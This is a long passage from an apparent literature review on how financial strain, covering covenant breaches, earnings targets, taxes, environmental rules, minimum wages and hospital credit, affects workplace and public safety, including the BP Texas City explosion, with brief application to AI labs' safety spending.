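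In this example, a company with a net worth of $49 million has broken its covenant and one with $51 million has not, although they are in nearly the same condition. Chatterjee, Hass and Hribar (2023) used this similarity in *Debt Covenant Violations and Employee Safety* to study what happens when lenders gain power over a company. Their data cover 2,049 US companies between 2000 and 2017. They compared companies that had broken a covenant with those that had not, first across the whole sample and then only among companies within 20% of the threshold (a regression discontinuity design).

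In the year after a breach, companies had an average of 0.07 more safety violations than similar companies without a breach, an increase of about 22% relative to the average of 0.31. Close to the threshold, the increase was about 25%. Chatterjee and colleagues call these violations "accidents", but they are OSHA enforcement actions. Some follow an injury, and others follow a complaint or a planned inspection.

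The researchers also checked actual injuries at larger workplaces in dangerous industries. After a breach, these workplaces had about 0.35 more injuries per 100 full-time workers, or twice that without an adjustment for changes over time. The researchers also report that penalties rose by 83%, which seems inconsistent with their own estimate of 0.144 on a logarithmic scale. That estimate would normally mean an increase of about 15%.

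This study examines an actual or threatened loss of credit, so it addresses the question more directly than a study of debt levels. But it compares different companies rather than measuring each against its own baseline. Even close to the threshold, the companies that broke covenants owned more buildings and machinery than the others, so they may always have been more dangerous. When Chatterjee and colleagues reweighted the comparison group to match them on such characteristics, the estimated rise in violations shrank by about two fifths but remained statistically significant.

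Job cuts, rather than a smaller safety budget, may account for some of the rise. Chatterjee and colleagues cite Falato and Liang, who found that companies cut about 10% of their jobs in the year after a breach. The rise in violations was concentrated at companies with above-average debt, and companies with less debt showed no clear increase. Neither did heavily unionised companies, but the data included fewer of them, so a modest rise could have gone undetected.

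### Meeting the forecast

Managers may neglect safety even when their company has plenty of money. Analysts publish forecasts of listed companies' profits, and a company's share price can drop sharply if its profits fall short. When eBay missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent per share, its share price fell 22%.

Companies that match or barely beat earnings forecasts are more likely than others to have taken unusual steps to do so. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, found higher injury rates at these companies than at those that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. Their data, described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*, cover 868 companies between 2002 and 2011. At companies that matched the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents per share, about one worker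 in 24 had a recorded injury, compared with one in 27 elsewhere. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), they put the difference at roughly 12%, though their estimates ranged from 5% to 15% depending on what else they adjusted for.

Caskey and Ozel found signs that managers both cut spending and pushed employees harder. Among companies that barely met their forecasts, injuries were higher where discretionary spending per employee had fallen unusually far. This spending covers much more than safety, but it includes training and supervision. Injuries were also higher where each employee produced more. At these companies, a 10% increase in output per employee went with about 1% more injuries, relative to other companies.

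Companies that badly missed their earnings forecasts probably include many with serious money problems, yet they had fewer injuries than companies that just met theirs. A manager who is a cent short of the forecast may be able to reach it by skipping a training course this quarter, while one who is certain to miss it gains little from doing so. This could help explain why Cohn and Wardlaw found no consistent link between cash and injuries, though missing a forecast is not the same as running out of cash.

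The extra injuries were also less common where an injury would cost the company more, such as in states with expensive workers' compensation insurance and at companies that relied heavily on government contracts, since governments may refuse bids from firms with poor safety records. They were less common in highly unionised industries too.

Later studies suggest that outside scrutiny can either help or harm safety. Qian, Crilly and colleagues (2023) found injury rates 10% higher at companies under pressure from short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that workplaces within easy reach of headquarters usually have fewer violations, but more when managers are under pressure to meet a forecast. Visitors from headquarters may press a plant to fix its guard rails or to speed up the line, depending on their priorities.

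*Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds that companies followed by more analysts had fewer injuries, especially where internal oversight was weak. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety when they presented their results to investors. This finding and Caskey and Ozel's could both be true, despite the apparent contradiction. Analysts who ask about safety may make a company more careful in general, while its managers may still cut corners to meet analysts' forecasts in a quarter when profits are about to fall just short.

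### Fewer violations at indebted firms

Filer and Golbe's *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment in Workplace Safety* (2003), the earlier study that Cohn and Wardlaw were answering, found fewer violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw object that the sample was small, that the study did not compare each workplace or firm with itself over time, and that violations are a doubtful measure of safety. Their doubts about violations are supported by the low inspection rate, since OSHA and its state partners inspected fewer than 1.2% of American worksites in 2012.

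The lack of a comparison over time probably didn't reverse the result, because Cohn and Wardlaw found more injuries at companies with more debt even before they compared each workplace with its own baseline. The use of violations can't fully explain the reversal either, because Chatterjee and colleagues also counted violations and found that they rose after a breach. The small sample may be the strongest of the three objections.

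Both results may also be real, with the amount of debt mattering less than whether lenders are still comfortable with it. Among companies close to breaking a covenant, Chatterjee and colleagues found no clear link between the amount of debt and the number of violations once they had accounted for the breach. A company that can easily pay its interest has a reason to avoid waste and costly accidents, as Jensen's argument about debt implies. Once it breaks a covenant, its lender may also want savings within months. If so, a sample made up mostly of companies that can easily pay could easily show fewer violations at firms with more debt. Cohn and Wardlaw's result would then have to come largely from companies struggling with their debts. Their evidence doesn't settle this, although the stronger response to cash at indebted companies is consistent with it.

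### Buyouts

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) found a large and lasting fall in workplace injuries after private equity funds bought companies. These funds buy companies largely with borrowed money that the companies themselves must repay, so injuries should rise after buyouts if debt makes workplaces more dangerous. In *Take-privates may make companies safer*, Cohn told the trade publication Buyouts that the researchers were a little surprised, because if anything they had expected the opposite.

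A study of buyouts of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007 matched 244 of these companies to more than 13,000 workplaces. After the buyouts, yearly injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per 100 employees, or 11% to 15%, relative to similar workplaces in the same industry. The fall began in the second year after the buyout and lasted at least until the fourth.

Employment usually falls after a buyout, so workers may have reported fewer of their injuries, as they seem to in recessions. But Cohn and colleagues also found that inspectors who arrived without warning were less likely to find violations, which underreporting by workers wouldn't explain. The companies also concentrated their job cuts at workplaces with relatively few injuries, so they had not simply closed their most dangerous sites.

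Injuries fell less after buyouts that used more debt. This estimate is imprecise because the researchers knew debt levels for only some of the companies, but its size and direction match the earlier finding that debt raises injuries. Cohn and colleagues conclude that other changes reduced injuries by more than the debt raised them.

Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate implies that injuries would rise by about 11% if a buyout raised a company's debt by two standard deviations, from 23% of its assets (the average in their data) to 67%. For injuries to fall by 13% overall, the buyout's other changes would have to reduce them by more than a fifth.

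Executives interviewed by Cohn and colleagues described changes that might have reduced injuries. New owners collected more information from across the company, sometimes including safety records, and focused the company on its core business. Some redesigned the work so that employees handled goods less often. Replacing the chief executive did not seem to help, since injuries fell by less at companies that did so.

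Less pressure from the stock market may also have contributed. Injuries fell more at companies that showed signs of short-term pressure before the buyout, such as unusual accounting adjustments to profits or shareholders who traded often. In a 2018 draft of the same paper, injuries did not fall after buyouts of companies that were already private and so had no quarterly forecasts to meet. This fits Caskey and Ozel's findings, although listed and private companies differ in many other ways. The new owners also had a financial reason to improve safety, since companies where injuries fell further were more likely to return to the stock market later, which is usually the most profitable way for a private equity fund to sell.

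A buyout also differs from a credit shock, even if the company ends up with the same debt. The fund chooses a company it thinks can carry the loan, and it can plan the repayments. A company whose loans came due in early 2008 had to find the money when hardly anyone was lending.

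## What happens to safety when a firm's costs rise?

A rise in costs affects safety spending in two ways. The firm can no longer afford everything it used to buy, which puts pressure on all spending, including safety. Economists call this the income effect. The firm also has reason to use less of whatever became more expensive, which is the substitution effect. This can help or hurt safety, depending on how much of the expensive input safety work uses.

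Suppose a factory spends $10 million a year on safety and $90 million on everything else, and wages make up 40% of the $90 million. Wages then rise by 10%.

| Wages as a share of safety's cost | Rise in the cost of safety | Rise in the cost of everything else | Cost of doing the same as before | Reason to shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 4% | $103.6m | Towards safety |
| 40% | 4% | 4% | $104.0m | None |
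| 80% | 8% | 4% | $104.4m | Away from safety |

The factory needs about 4% more money in every case, and if it can't find that money it has to cut something. Sprinklers and machine guards use little labour once installed, so they have become cheaper compared with everything else the factory buys. Supervision and training, which make up most of the safety spending in the Ontario survey, have become more expensive by comparison. So we should expect a rise in an input's price to harm safety most where safety work uses a lot of that input, or where the firm is already short of money.

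Higher costs can also make a workplace safer. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and labor markets* treats a pollution rule as a rise in the cost of capital, which leads a firm to produce less. When a firm earns less on each unit, it also gives up less income by putting resources into safety instead of production, as happened at American mines when metal prices fell.

### A tax on profits

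A profit tax comes closest to a pure income effect because it takes money from a firm without making any one input much more expensive. *Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* uses 13 increases and 20 cuts in US states' corporate tax rates between 2002 and 2011. The average increase was 0.8 percentage points. In the year after an increase, injuries rose by about 0.65 per 100 full-time workers, or 6%, compared with workplaces in states that didn't change their rates. They rose by 9.4% compared with workplaces just across the state border. These estimates come from a 2018 draft of a study that Bradley, Mao and Zhang published in 2023.

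Companies pay state tax where they operate, not where they have their headquarters. This made it possible to compare the same company's workplaces in different states. Tyson Foods, for example, has one plant in Benton County, Arkansas, and another just over the border in McDonald County, Missouri. Seven of the eight estimates that compared a company's workplaces in neighbouring states or counties showed a statistically significant rise in injuries after a tax increase.

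The effect is probably too large to be caused by lost cash alone. If a company's yearly profit equals a tenth of its assets, an extra 0.8% tax on that profit costs 0.08% of its assets. The three events that Cohn and Wardlaw studied imply that a cash shock nearly 200 times as large changes injuries by only 8% to 12%.

Profit targets may explain part of the gap. After tax increases, injuries rose at companies that only just met analysts' forecasts, but not measurably at other companies. Even a small tax bill could push a company that close to its forecast below it. Caskey and Ozel had also found more injuries at companies that only just met forecasts. The rise after tax increases was also concentrated in industries with few union members and at companies with poor safety ratings.

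Some of the rise in injuries may be a return to normal. Injuries in the states that raised taxes had been falling gradually and dipped in the year of the tax increase, and part of the jump that followed disappeared a year later. A test found no significant difference between the two groups before the tax increases, but such tests can easily miss a modest one.

Tax cuts had no clear effect on injuries. This is some evidence against the idea that firms would spend more on safety if they had more money, and it differs from what Cohn and Wardlaw found after the 2004 tax holiday. The result fits better with managers protecting a profit target, since they would have to find savings after a tax increase but wouldn't have to reverse them after a tax cut.

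### Rules against pollution

Environmental rules make it more expensive to pollute. Safety supervisors' work causes little pollution, so the substitution effect gives a firm no reason to cut it. But the firm may have to pay for filters, permits or new machinery, which may leave less money for other spending, including safety.

Effah, Qi and Zhang (2024) studied three sets of American rules in *The Unseen Cost of Green Policies*, a draft they describe as very preliminary. They counted the safety violations that inspectors recorded at polluting plants before and after stricter rules took effect, and compared the plants that came under those rules with the plants that did not.

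| Stricter rule | Plants affected | Comparison plants | Largest rise in violations, as reported | The same estimate, converted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California carbon market, 2013 | In California | In other states | 91% | 149% |
| Clean Air Act amendments, 1990 | In counties that newly failed an air quality standard | In counties that continued to pass | 69% | 99% |
| Revised air quality standards, 1987–2021 | In counties that began to fail | In counties that never failed | 38% | 46% |

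The last column corrects an error in the draft by Effah and colleagues, who read the statistical model's estimates as percentage changes in violations. The estimates are changes in the natural logarithm of violations, so 0.913 means that violations were multiplied by e^0.913, or about 2.5, which is a rise of 149%.

The California estimate that a carbon price more than doubled safety violations is hard to believe. It rests on only 1,303 yearly plant records. The study also counts violations per plant rather than per inspection, so more frequent inspections of the affected plants would raise the count. Still, all three comparisons point in the same direction, and in each the two groups of plants had similar trends before the rules changed.

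A shortage of money seems to be part of the reason. Violations rose at private firms, small firms and firms that paid out little to shareholders, but not measurably at large or listed firms. Firms under stricter air quality rules also employed fewer safety staff afterwards. The penalties give firms good reason to put pollution control ahead of safety. The maximum fine for a serious safety violation was $16,131 in 2024. Environmental penalties between 2000 and 2021 averaged over $1.6 million in one database, though that average is inflated because the database leaves out small fines.

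New equipment also brings new dangers. For example, a firm can meet the air standards by burning off waste gases in a tall flare, but burning liquid can fall from it. Effah and colleagues used patents for cleaner technology as a rough measure of how much a firm had changed its production. Firms with more of these patents had more violations after the rules tightened, but mainly if they were short of money. Better-funded firms apparently changed their equipment without becoming less safe. So some of the extra violations may come from unfamiliar work that a firm couldn't afford to prepare for, even if it never cut its safety budget.

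China provides more direct evidence on safety spending. A revised environmental law that took effect in January 2015 removed a 1 million yuan limit on fines and let officials fine a polluter again for each day it failed to comply. *Dying to Survive* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared heavily polluting industries with other industries in the same cities between 2008 and 2017. After the law changed, the average city had 0.17 more accidents a year in heavily polluting industries, relative to the others, or about 60% of the average number across the two groups. The difference was larger in the 47 cities where the government enforced pollution rules most strictly.

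Chen and colleagues counted accidents in news reports, and press censorship tightened during the period. Reported accidents fell overall after 2013. If censors removed the same percentage of reports in every industry, the comparison industries would lose more reports because they had more, and the polluting industries would seem to have become more dangerous relative to them. However, Chen and colleagues found similar results when they compared percentage changes, which should remove this particular problem, and a similar pattern in official accident records.

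Chen and colleagues then looked at the money that companies listed on China's stock markets set aside for safe production. After the law changed, this amount fell by roughly a third at heavily polluting companies relative to other companies, after adjusting for size. The exact figure is doubtful because many companies reported setting aside nothing, and zeros can distort these estimates, as they may have in the mining study. The fall also appeared when the researchers left out the zeros. Few other studies can show that safety spending itself fell when another cost rose.

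The paper's best-known example is less convincing. In 2019, an explosion at a chemical plant in Xiangshui killed 78 people. Regulators had fined the company ten times for breaking environmental rules, and the plant had closed for four months in 2018 after state television exposed its pollution. Chen and colleagues suggest that this pressure led the company to neglect safety. But inspectors had found unqualified staff and incomplete equipment there before the shutdown, and a company that ignores pollution rules may well ignore safety rules too.

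### Moving work out of California

Some firms avoid a higher cost by moving the work. California's carbon market requires plants that emit at least 25,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year to have a permit for each ton. According to Effah and colleagues, *Real effects of climate policy* (Bartram, Hou and Kim, 2022) found that financially constrained firms shifted emissions and production to similar plants with spare capacity in other states. Permits cost constrained firms with high-emission plants about $20 million, equal to 9% of the average firm's tax bill.

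This is a substitution effect between places rather than inputs. The firms kept polluting but moved to where pollution was free. The two effects can also interact, since the firms that moved were the ones short of money.

Being able to move production elsewhere may have protected safety at the plants under stricter rules. Effah and colleagues found that when a county began to fail air quality standards, violations rose by about 144% (converted from their estimate) at firms whose plants were all in regulated areas, compared with about 27% at firms that also had plants elsewhere. But some of the harm may have moved with the production, because plants that take on another plant's work get busier, and busier plants tend to be more dangerous.

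### Higher wages

Unlike a tax or a pollution rule, a higher minimum wage can make safety work itself more expensive. A restaurant has to pay its staff for the hours they spend cleaning or learning to use a fryer.

*Minimum Wages and Workplace Injuries* (Davies, Park and Stansbury, 2026) uses all workers' compensation claims in California from 2000 to 2019. It compares occupations where many people earn close to the minimum wage with occupations in the same metropolitan area where few do, which controls for anything that affected the whole area, such as a local boom. When the minimum wage rose by 10%, injuries rose by 7.2% in an occupation where everyone earned close to it. An earlier draft (2024) put the figure at 11%. Among low-wage workers as a whole, injuries rose by about 4%, or two more a year per 1,000 workers, according to the Upjohn Institute's *Higher minimum wages bring an unexpected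 cost* (2026).

Faster work probably explains much of the rise in injuries. Injuries from repeated strain, such as carpal tunnel syndrome, rose almost twice as much as injuries overall. These injuries depend heavily on how fast people work and are less likely to be caused by worn-out safety equipment. When paid hours become more expensive, employers can use fewer of them by making people work faster, which can hurt workers even if the safety budget stays the same. One-off accidents also rose, and Davies and colleagues could not tell whether a faster pace or lower safety spending caused the increase.

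Two other American studies found more injuries after minimum wages rose. *Does Minimum Wage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Hradil) covers 1996 to 2013. *Unintended workplace safety consequences of minimum wages* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) found that injury rates rose by 4.6% after large increases, with a stronger effect at firms likely to be short of money. Small increases may have reduced injuries, but the evidence is only suggestive.

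*A higher minimum wage promotes workplace safety* (LaFiandra and Schwab, 2023) compared restaurants in American states that raised their minimum wage between 1992 and 2016 with restaurants in states that did not. A 10% higher minimum wage went with roughly 7% to 13% fewer accidents that killed a worker or put at least two in hospital, the opposite of what we would expect if restaurants responded to higher costs by cutting safety. The size of the difference is uncertain because such accidents are so rare that nearly 80% of the yearly state figures were zero.

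Higher wages might make restaurants safer. Better-paid staff stay longer, and new staff get hurt most often. Higher wages also push some struggling restaurants out of business, and these may be the ones that neglected safety. In that case the industry's accident record would improve even if no surviving restaurant became safer.

LaFiandra and Schwab object that studies of all industries, such as Hradil's, include many workers whom the minimum wage hardly affects. Only 1.2% of manufacturing workers earned the minimum wage or less, yet Hradil found more injuries in manufacturing. This is a fair criticism of Hradil but not of Davies and colleagues, who measured how many workers in each occupation earned close to the minimum. Their California study also covers far more injuries, so it is probably the better guide to ordinary injuries. Deaths and serious accidents in restaurants could still have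 changed differently.

### Fire extinguishers and clean kitchens

Restaurants also offer a rough test of whether the effect of rising costs on safety depends on how much safety work uses the input that became more expensive. LaFiandra and Schwab found fewer safety violations per routine inspection after the minimum wage rose. The most common violations in restaurants include faulty wiring and problems with fire extinguishers, which take equipment or an electrician to fix and very little low-wage labour.

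Keeping a kitchen clean takes a lot of labor. Chakrabarti, Devaraj and Patel (2021), in *Minimum wage and restaurant hygiene violations*, compared Seattle, which raised its minimum wage, with nearby Bellevue, where the same health department inspects restaurants. When the minimum wage rose by $0.25 after adjusting for inflation, hygiene violation scores in Seattle rose by at least 8%. The increase was clear for minor violations, but the evidence on severe ones was mixed.

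After minimum wage increases, wiring improved but kitchens got dirtier, as expected from the factory example, because only cleaning had become much more expensive. Older research that LaFiandra and Schwab cite also found less job training when the minimum wage was higher. Training, like cleaning, takes up paid hours.

This evidence is limited. The hygiene result comes from one pair of cities, and the estimate changed a great deal between versions. QSRweb, a restaurant trade publication, reported an earlier estimate of 6.4% more violations for each extra dollar, and the later estimate is about five times as much per dollar. The restaurants in the two studies also differed in place and period. A proper test would follow the same firms through the same rise in costs and compare safety work that uses a lot of the expensive input with safety work that uses little, but none of these studies does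 that.

Better evidence shows that higher costs do the most harm at firms already short of money. Effah and colleagues found this for environmental rules, and Liu and colleagues found it for minimum wages. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Bilokha, Hasan and colleagues found a similar pattern in employment, which minimum wage increases reduced only at financially constrained firms. The weak point in this evidence is how researchers decide which firms are short of money. Effah and colleagues, for example, count small and private firms as constrained, but such firms may also have fewer safety specialists to help them through a change.

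Compute at an AI lab is more like labour in a kitchen than pollution at a factory, because safety researchers use it too. Even so, a lab wouldn't necessarily cut safety work hardest if compute became more expensive. In the factory example, the firm had reason to shift away from safety only when safety used more of the expensive input per dollar than its other work did. Most of the cost of testing a finished model may be staff time, while most of the cost of training a new one is compute. If so, a higher compute price would make testing cheaper relative to training, although a lab short of money might still cut both.

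## Does the pattern hold where passengers, patients and neighbours bear the harm?

In the studies so far, most of the people hurt worked for the firm that was short of money. If an AI model caused serious harm, most of the victims would probably be outside the lab that built it. Studies of harm to customers and the public are therefore a closer guide to AI than records of workplace injuries.

A firm may have less reason to protect outsiders than its own staff. Workers can see at least some of the dangers they face and can demand higher pay in return. Passengers can't read an airline's maintenance records, although they may avoid the airline after a crash. People who live near a chemical plant usually buy nothing from it, so they can't respond to danger by switching to a competitor.

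In most industries that researchers have studied, outsiders suffer more harm when firms run short of money. American nuclear plants are the main exception, but their owners were not short of money.

### Airlines, trucks and recalls

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986. She counted accidents, meaning events that killed or seriously injured someone or badly damaged the aircraft. These are hard to hide, so underreporting is a much smaller problem than with workplace injuries. But the average airline had only 1.3 accidents a year, and a fatal one about every six years.

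Rose compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because a crash can lower profit in the year it happens. She also adjusted for the number and length of flights, the share that were international, and anything that affected all airlines in a given year.

An airline whose margin was 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher had 7.4% fewer accidents the next year. For an airline with a typical record in the 1980s, that is 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is statistically significant only by a loose standard, but the effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. Differences between well-run and badly run airlines are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Cohn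 and Wardlaw's result for cash disappeared in the same kind of comparison.

The link was strongest at small airlines, where a margin one percentage point higher went with 2% to 3% fewer accidents. The largest airlines showed no clear link. The accident data are too sparse to establish that difference, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are dangerous events that end without serious injury or damage. These data cover 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986. With a margin one percentage point higher, small airlines reported 4% to 8% fewer incidents and medium-sized ones about 2% to 3% fewer, but large airlines reported more.

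Airlines have some discretion over which incidents they report. If struggling airlines report fewer, the true link at small airlines is stronger than it looks. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may give them less freedom to cut corners.

Later studies mostly support her finding. Cohn and Wardlaw cite Dionne and colleagues (1997), who found more serious accidents at airlines with lower margins. That study also found some evidence that debt affected accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. This fits Shavell's argument about limited liability. Phillips and Sertsios (2013), whom Cohn and Wardlaw also cite, found that airlines in financial distress mishandle more baggage and arrive on time less often. That could mean that they cut back on everything, including maintenance, or that they let service slip to protect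 maintenance.

A more recent study by Madsen covered 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to Brigham Young University, it found that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident became 7% less likely for every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal.

Rose's findings suggest that airlines should have more accidents after a terrible year, not fewer. But she measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured how far it was from its own target. An airline can have low profits for years and still be close to a modest target. Madsen's result resembles Caskey and Ozel's finding that injuries were highest at companies that only just met their profit forecasts. Rose and Madsen could both be right if low profits make airlines less safe in general and being close to a target adds to the danger.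 Even so, Madsen's study is evidence against the idea that safety gets steadily worse as losses grow.

The evidence on trucks and consumer products is thinner. Cohn and Wardlaw cite a 1992 study by Beard, who found that trucking companies that investors valued more highly had fewer violations in roadside inspections. They also cite a 2014 draft by Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, who found that firms with more debt were more likely to recall a product.

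Neither result shows that a shortage of money was the cause. Investors may pay more for a well-run trucking company, and a well-run company probably looks after its brakes. A recall depends on a firm's decision as well as on a defect, and a firm short of money has reason to put off an expensive recall, so counting recalls may understate the defects at indebted firms.

### Hospitals whose banks lent less

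The best evidence on patients comes from *Merchants of Death* (Aghamolla, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2024), a study of what happened to hospitals after their banks went through stress tests. In these tests, which US law began to require of large banks in 2012, the Federal Reserve estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Banks tend to respond by lending less to risky borrowers, and hospitals are risky because their profits are thin. The law selected banks by size, so whether a hospital's bank was tested did not depend on how well the hospital treated its patients.

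A December 2022 draft of the study covers 3,658 hospitals from 2010 to 2016, including 505 that had borrowed from a bank that took a test. After the tests, new loans to these 505 hospitals were 36% smaller, and their interest rates were 0.63 to 0.75 percentage points higher. The researchers estimate that the extra interest came to about $1.08 million a year for the average affected hospital, or 13.5% of an average hospital's profit.

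The hospitals made up the money by treating more people. Each took in about 367 more patients a year, without a significant increase in beds, and revenue from patients rose by 5.7%. Records from 15 states show that the number of doctors treating each type of condition stayed the same, so each doctor had more patients. The hospitals also did fewer procedures on each patient they admitted.

Care got worse on most measures. One measure is how often heart attack patients who need a blocked artery opened have this done within 90 minutes of arriving. Failures rose by 14% to 22% relative to the average on five of six such measures. The share of patients who unexpectedly had to return to hospital within 30 days rose by 0.3 percentage points. For comparison, a federal programme that penalises hospitals for such returns had reduced them by 0.4 points among pneumonia patients. Patients surveyed at the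 affected hospitals were less satisfied with pain control and with how well doctors and nurses communicated.

Deaths within 30 days among pneumonia patients rose by 9.6%, which Aghamolla and colleagues convert to 859 extra deaths a year, or 1.7 per affected hospital. This figure probably overstates the harm from worse care, because it is based on the number of deaths and these hospitals were treating more patients, some of whom would have died at another hospital. Readmissions of pneumonia patients, for example, rose by 10.1%, but the readmission rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points. However, the pneumonia death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, also rose significantly, so the increase in patients can't explain all of the extra deaths.

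The effects were stronger at hospitals that relied more on bank loans, had less cash, or had banks that came closer to failing the test. This makes it more likely that the loss of credit caused them.

In the mining model of Charles and colleagues, a loss of credit gives a firm no new reason to produce more. But it gave these hospitals a reason to treat more patients, because payments from patients could replace some of the lost credit. The hospitals spread the same doctors across more patients, and they may never have cut anything an accountant would call safety spending.

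The federal penalties could make the problem worse. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, pays less to hospitals where too many patients return unexpectedly. Affected hospitals were 4.6% more likely to be in the group with the largest penalty. The penalty gives hospitals a reason to improve, but it also takes money from some whose care got worse because they were short of money.

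Hospitals that lose money sometimes change which services they offer rather than treat more people. Aghamolla and colleagues cite Dranove and colleagues (2017), who found that non-profit hospitals that lost money on their investments in the 2008 financial crisis offered fewer unprofitable services on average. Adelino and colleagues (2019) found that only the hardest-hit hospitals moved towards more profitable procedures. Closing a service can hurt patients too, but the harm won't appear in the hospital's own death rate.

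### Neighbours of polluting plants

People who live near a factory have even less influence over it than patients have over a hospital. Xu and Kim (2022), in *Financial Constraints and Corporate Environmental Policies*, studied the toxic chemicals that listed US companies release. A company can recycle or treat these chemicals, but releasing them into the environment is often cheapest. US plants release about 65% of the toxic waste they produce.

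In a summary of their study, Xu and Kim describe three events that made it easier for companies to get money between 1990 and 2014. The first was the 2004 tax holiday that Cohn and Wardlaw also used. The second was a rise in the value of companies' real estate, which they could offer to lenders as collateral. The third was a flow of money into mutual funds, which temporarily raised the share prices of companies the funds held and let those companies sell new shares more cheaply. Toxic releases fell by 8% to 18% across the three events, or about 14% on average.

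Workplace injuries fell by only about 2% after the tax holiday, so pollution seems to respond much more strongly to money than injuries do. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different companies. Companies also control how much waste they treat more directly than they control injuries, which depend partly on luck and on how careful workers are. Still, we would expect a larger effect on pollution if companies protect their own workers more than their neighbours.

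Enforcement strongly influenced where companies polluted. Plants in areas that fail federal air standards, where monitoring is closer and penalties are heavier, released 30% less than plants elsewhere. Companies shifted pollution-control spending to these areas from places with looser rules. A shortage of money affected small polluters, which regulators watch less closely, much more than large ones. Rose found a similar difference between small and large airlines. Financial constraints also had a larger effect on toxic releases when enforcement weakened.

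Xu and Kim's estimates of the cost to society are less reliable, because at least one of them must be wrong. They calculate that the average company short of money spends $7.14 million less a year on pollution control and that this costs the public $428 million. But they put the total cost for all companies over the whole period at about $8 billion, which 19 such companies would reach in a single year.

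Two draft studies support the main finding. Goetz (2018), in *Financial constraints and corporate environmental responsibility*, found that after a change in US monetary policy made it easier for some companies to raise money, their plants released fewer toxic chemicals and were more likely to take steps to reduce pollution. Gong and Wang (2023), in *Access to Debt and Corporate Environmental Performance*, found that toxic emissions also fell after US states passed laws that made it easier for companies to borrow.

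This doesn't contradict Cohn and Wardlaw's result for debt, because being able to take out a new loan is different from already owing a lot.

### The explosion at Texas City

The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery is one of the best-documented disasters to follow budget cuts. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's full investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), draws on 370 interviews and more than 30,000 documents.

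On 23 March 2005, workers restarted part of the refinery after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower without letting any out. The gauge showed the level falling when it was rising, and a backup alarm failed. Liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe, and the pressure forced open three relief valves. The liquid then shot out of a tall stack that had no flare to burn it off. A cloud of vapour formed, and an idling pickup truck probably ignited it. All 15 people who died were contractors working in or near trailers, some as close as 121 feet to the base of the stack. The blast damaged houses up to three quarters of a mile away, and 43,000 people had to stay indoors.

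The refinery had been cutting its spending for more than a decade, first under the oil company Amoco and then under BP, which merged with Amoco in 1999.

| Spending at Texas City | Period | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed costs, such as pay, training and routine maintenance | 1992–1999 | −52% |
| All capital spending | 1992–2000 | −84% |
| Capital spending on safe operation, health and the environment | 1992–2002 | −78% |
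| Fixed costs, after inflation | 1998–1999 | −23% |
| Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance | 1998–1999 | −45% |

The last two rows cover the year of the merger, when BP's chief executive ordered the 25% cut. Capital spending on safety and compliance fell by $33 million, and its percentage fall was almost twice that of fixed costs. Over the longer period, however, it fell slightly less than capital spending as a whole, so it may have fallen mainly because the refinery had almost stopped investing in anything, rather than because managers cut safety hardest.

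Managers also cut fire drills, safety committee meetings, inspection staff and training courses. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, but the company chose a cheaper option. Another internal study that year recommended spending $235 million more on maintenance. Shortly afterwards, a senior executive in London told managers that BP's refining business was in "crisis mode", and one manager at Texas City ordered savings that included a halt to new training courses. BP set a target of a further 25% cut in 2005.

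BP disputed that the cuts caused the explosion. A spokesman said the company's own inquiry had not identified earlier budget decisions as a critical factor or an immediate cause, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Federal probe cites budget cuts for BP plant blast*. The immediate causes were a closed valve, a broken gauge and an alarm that did not sound. But in an internal analysis of October 2002, two and a half years before the explosion, BP had blamed the refinery's poor condition on cuts to maintenance spending over the previous decade.

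One case can show how a budget cut leads to an accident. The record of this one includes the managers' orders, the items they cut and the faults that followed. The head of another BP refinery thought at the time that the 25% cut was unsafe and refused to carry it out in full.

But one case can't show how often budget cuts end in disaster, or how much they raise the risk. Investigators studied Texas City because it exploded. BP's other refineries received the same order in 1999, and a proper test would compare how much each one cut with its accident record. We also can't be sure that more money would have prevented this explosion. The stack's design dated from the 1950s, and in 1997 Amoco had already passed up a chance to connect it to a flare.

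The case also shows that a large potential loss doesn't always stop a firm from cutting safety spending. The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion, so the $33 million cut wasn't worth it even for BP. But managers had little personal reason to prevent such a rare event. In the refinery's bonus plan, cost savings counted for 50% and safety for 10%, and the only measure of safety in 2003 and 2004 was the injury rate.

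Regulators added little pressure. OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, had visited the refinery several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising the risk of a disaster. After the explosion it fined BP $21 million, the largest fine it had ever issued but less than the refinery had saved on safety and compliance in a single year. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) called on OSHA to require oil and chemical companies to assess how budget cuts would affect safety.

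### Nuclear plants under new owners

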